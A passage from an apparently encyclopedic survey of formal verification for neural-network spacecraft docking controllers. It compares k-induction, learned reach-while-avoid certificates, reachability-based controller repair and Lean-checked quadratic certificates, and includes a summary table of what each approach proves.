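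Longer cycles remained, and they grew longer as the cells got smaller. Such cycles can be spurious. For example, if x′ = 0.9x, the cell from 1 to 2 has an arrow to itself because 2 moves to 1.8, but no run stays in the cell for more than seven steps. The arrow means only that some state stays in the cell for one step. Mandal and colleagues could rule out spurious cycles by hand for single cells, but not for cycles through several. In the companion paper, they trace the cycles to states with velocities near 0, where the policy's behaviour is hard to predict, especially close to the docking area.

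### Reach-while-avoid certificates

The approach that did prove docking uses a learned ranking function. A *reach-while-avoid certificate* is a function V of the state, with a lowest value γ, two levels β < α and some ε > 0, such that:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state;
- V falls by at least ε in the next step, from every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

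A run starts with V at most β, and V decreases at every step until the run reaches the goal, so V never reaches α and the run avoids every unsafe state. Since V cannot fall below γ, the run reaches the goal after at most (β − γ)/ε steps. The first two conditions are those of a barrier certificate, and the third also makes V a ranking function.

Each condition covers at most one step. The third condition needs one copy of the policy (40 neurons) and two copies of V (60 neurons each), for a total of 160 neurons, while the k-induction queries reached 480. The extra steps are no longer needed because training can shape V to decrease on every step, including those on which the craft has to move away from the chief.

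The policy and V train together in the same counterexample-guided loop used for neural barrier certificates, with Marabou as the solver. Here β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. If V never goes below −10, the guarantee allows up to 110 million steps, or three and a half years at one step per second. Docking certainly takes far fewer steps, since similar controllers average 50 to 60, but the certificate does not prove this. Training targets a drop in V of 10⁻⁴ per step, and verifying that drop would have made the bound a thousand times tighter.

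Plain certificates were hard to obtain. With five attempts of up to 12 hours each for five starting areas, only one attempt succeeded, for the smallest area, where x and y are between −1 and 1. Two changes helped:

- *Filtering* fixes V by hand, at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so that the network only has to learn the rest. All attempts then succeeded up to ±2 metres, two of five at ±3, and none beyond.
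- *Composition* uses several policies in sequence. The first handles starts near the chief. Each later one starts from a larger area and only has to bring the craft into the region that the previous certificate covers, where the previous policy takes over.

Mandal and colleagues used five stages to cover all starts at rest with x and y up to 11 metres. This took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage.

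The unsafe region includes every state in which the craft exceeds the speed limit or is more than a metre outside the starting square. The certificate therefore also proves that the craft stays within a metre of that square, which k-induction had not proved.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of a research programme on spacecraft autonomy, reports that the programme's collaboration with Stanford proved that the deputy eventually docks from anywhere in a bounded region and never crashes into the chief. That description fits the certificates, not the 71 k-induction queries. The paper also notes that such methods are still limited to small observation and action spaces and fairly simple dynamics.

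### Later work on docking

Retraining can also spoil behaviour that was fine before, so *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) repairs a controller locally instead. Its policies are Boolean circuits that divide the state space into cells and choose one fixed action in each, so the verifier can look up the action instead of bounding a neural network's output.

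The method pushes boxes of states forward step by step from the initial region. If a box can reach an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action in that cell, and if none helps, it goes back a step and tries there. On the docking task, it took more than 850 steps for every box to reach the goal. The method resembles grid reachability but avoids many of the spurious paths, because it follows boxes reachable from real starting states and tracks where in a cell they lie.

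They certified all three controllers, in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes. Another had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs but needed changes in five cells to pass. The third was safe in only 76 per cent of runs from the starting region, and changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total, repaired it. No entry in the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly verification competition, had certified the benchmark's full starting region, even for 40 steps.

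| | k-induction | Composed certificates | Reachability with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Positions up to 25 m, velocities up to 0.2 m/s | At rest, positions up to 11 m | A region containing the competition's |
| Controller | One network of 40 neurons | Five networks of 40 neurons | One Boolean circuit |
| Steps per query | 1 to 12 | 1 | 1, repeated more than 850 times |
| The craft approaches the chief | Proved, if it stays in the region | Proved | Proved |
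| It docks | Open | Proved | Proved |
| It keeps to the safety limits | Not checked | Proved | Proved |

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) covers docking under the same kind of equations with a much simpler certificate, a quadratic function V of the four state variables. V shrinks by a fixed factor ρ at each step, which limits how long docking can take. If ρ is 0.99 and V has to fall to a millionth of its initial value, the craft docks within 1,375 steps. The proof assistant Lean checks this bound, and also that the craft stays docked, which neither k-induction nor the reach-while-avoid certificates cover. However, the docking model leaves the thrust unlimited, while the deputy in the neural studies is limited to one newton in each direction.
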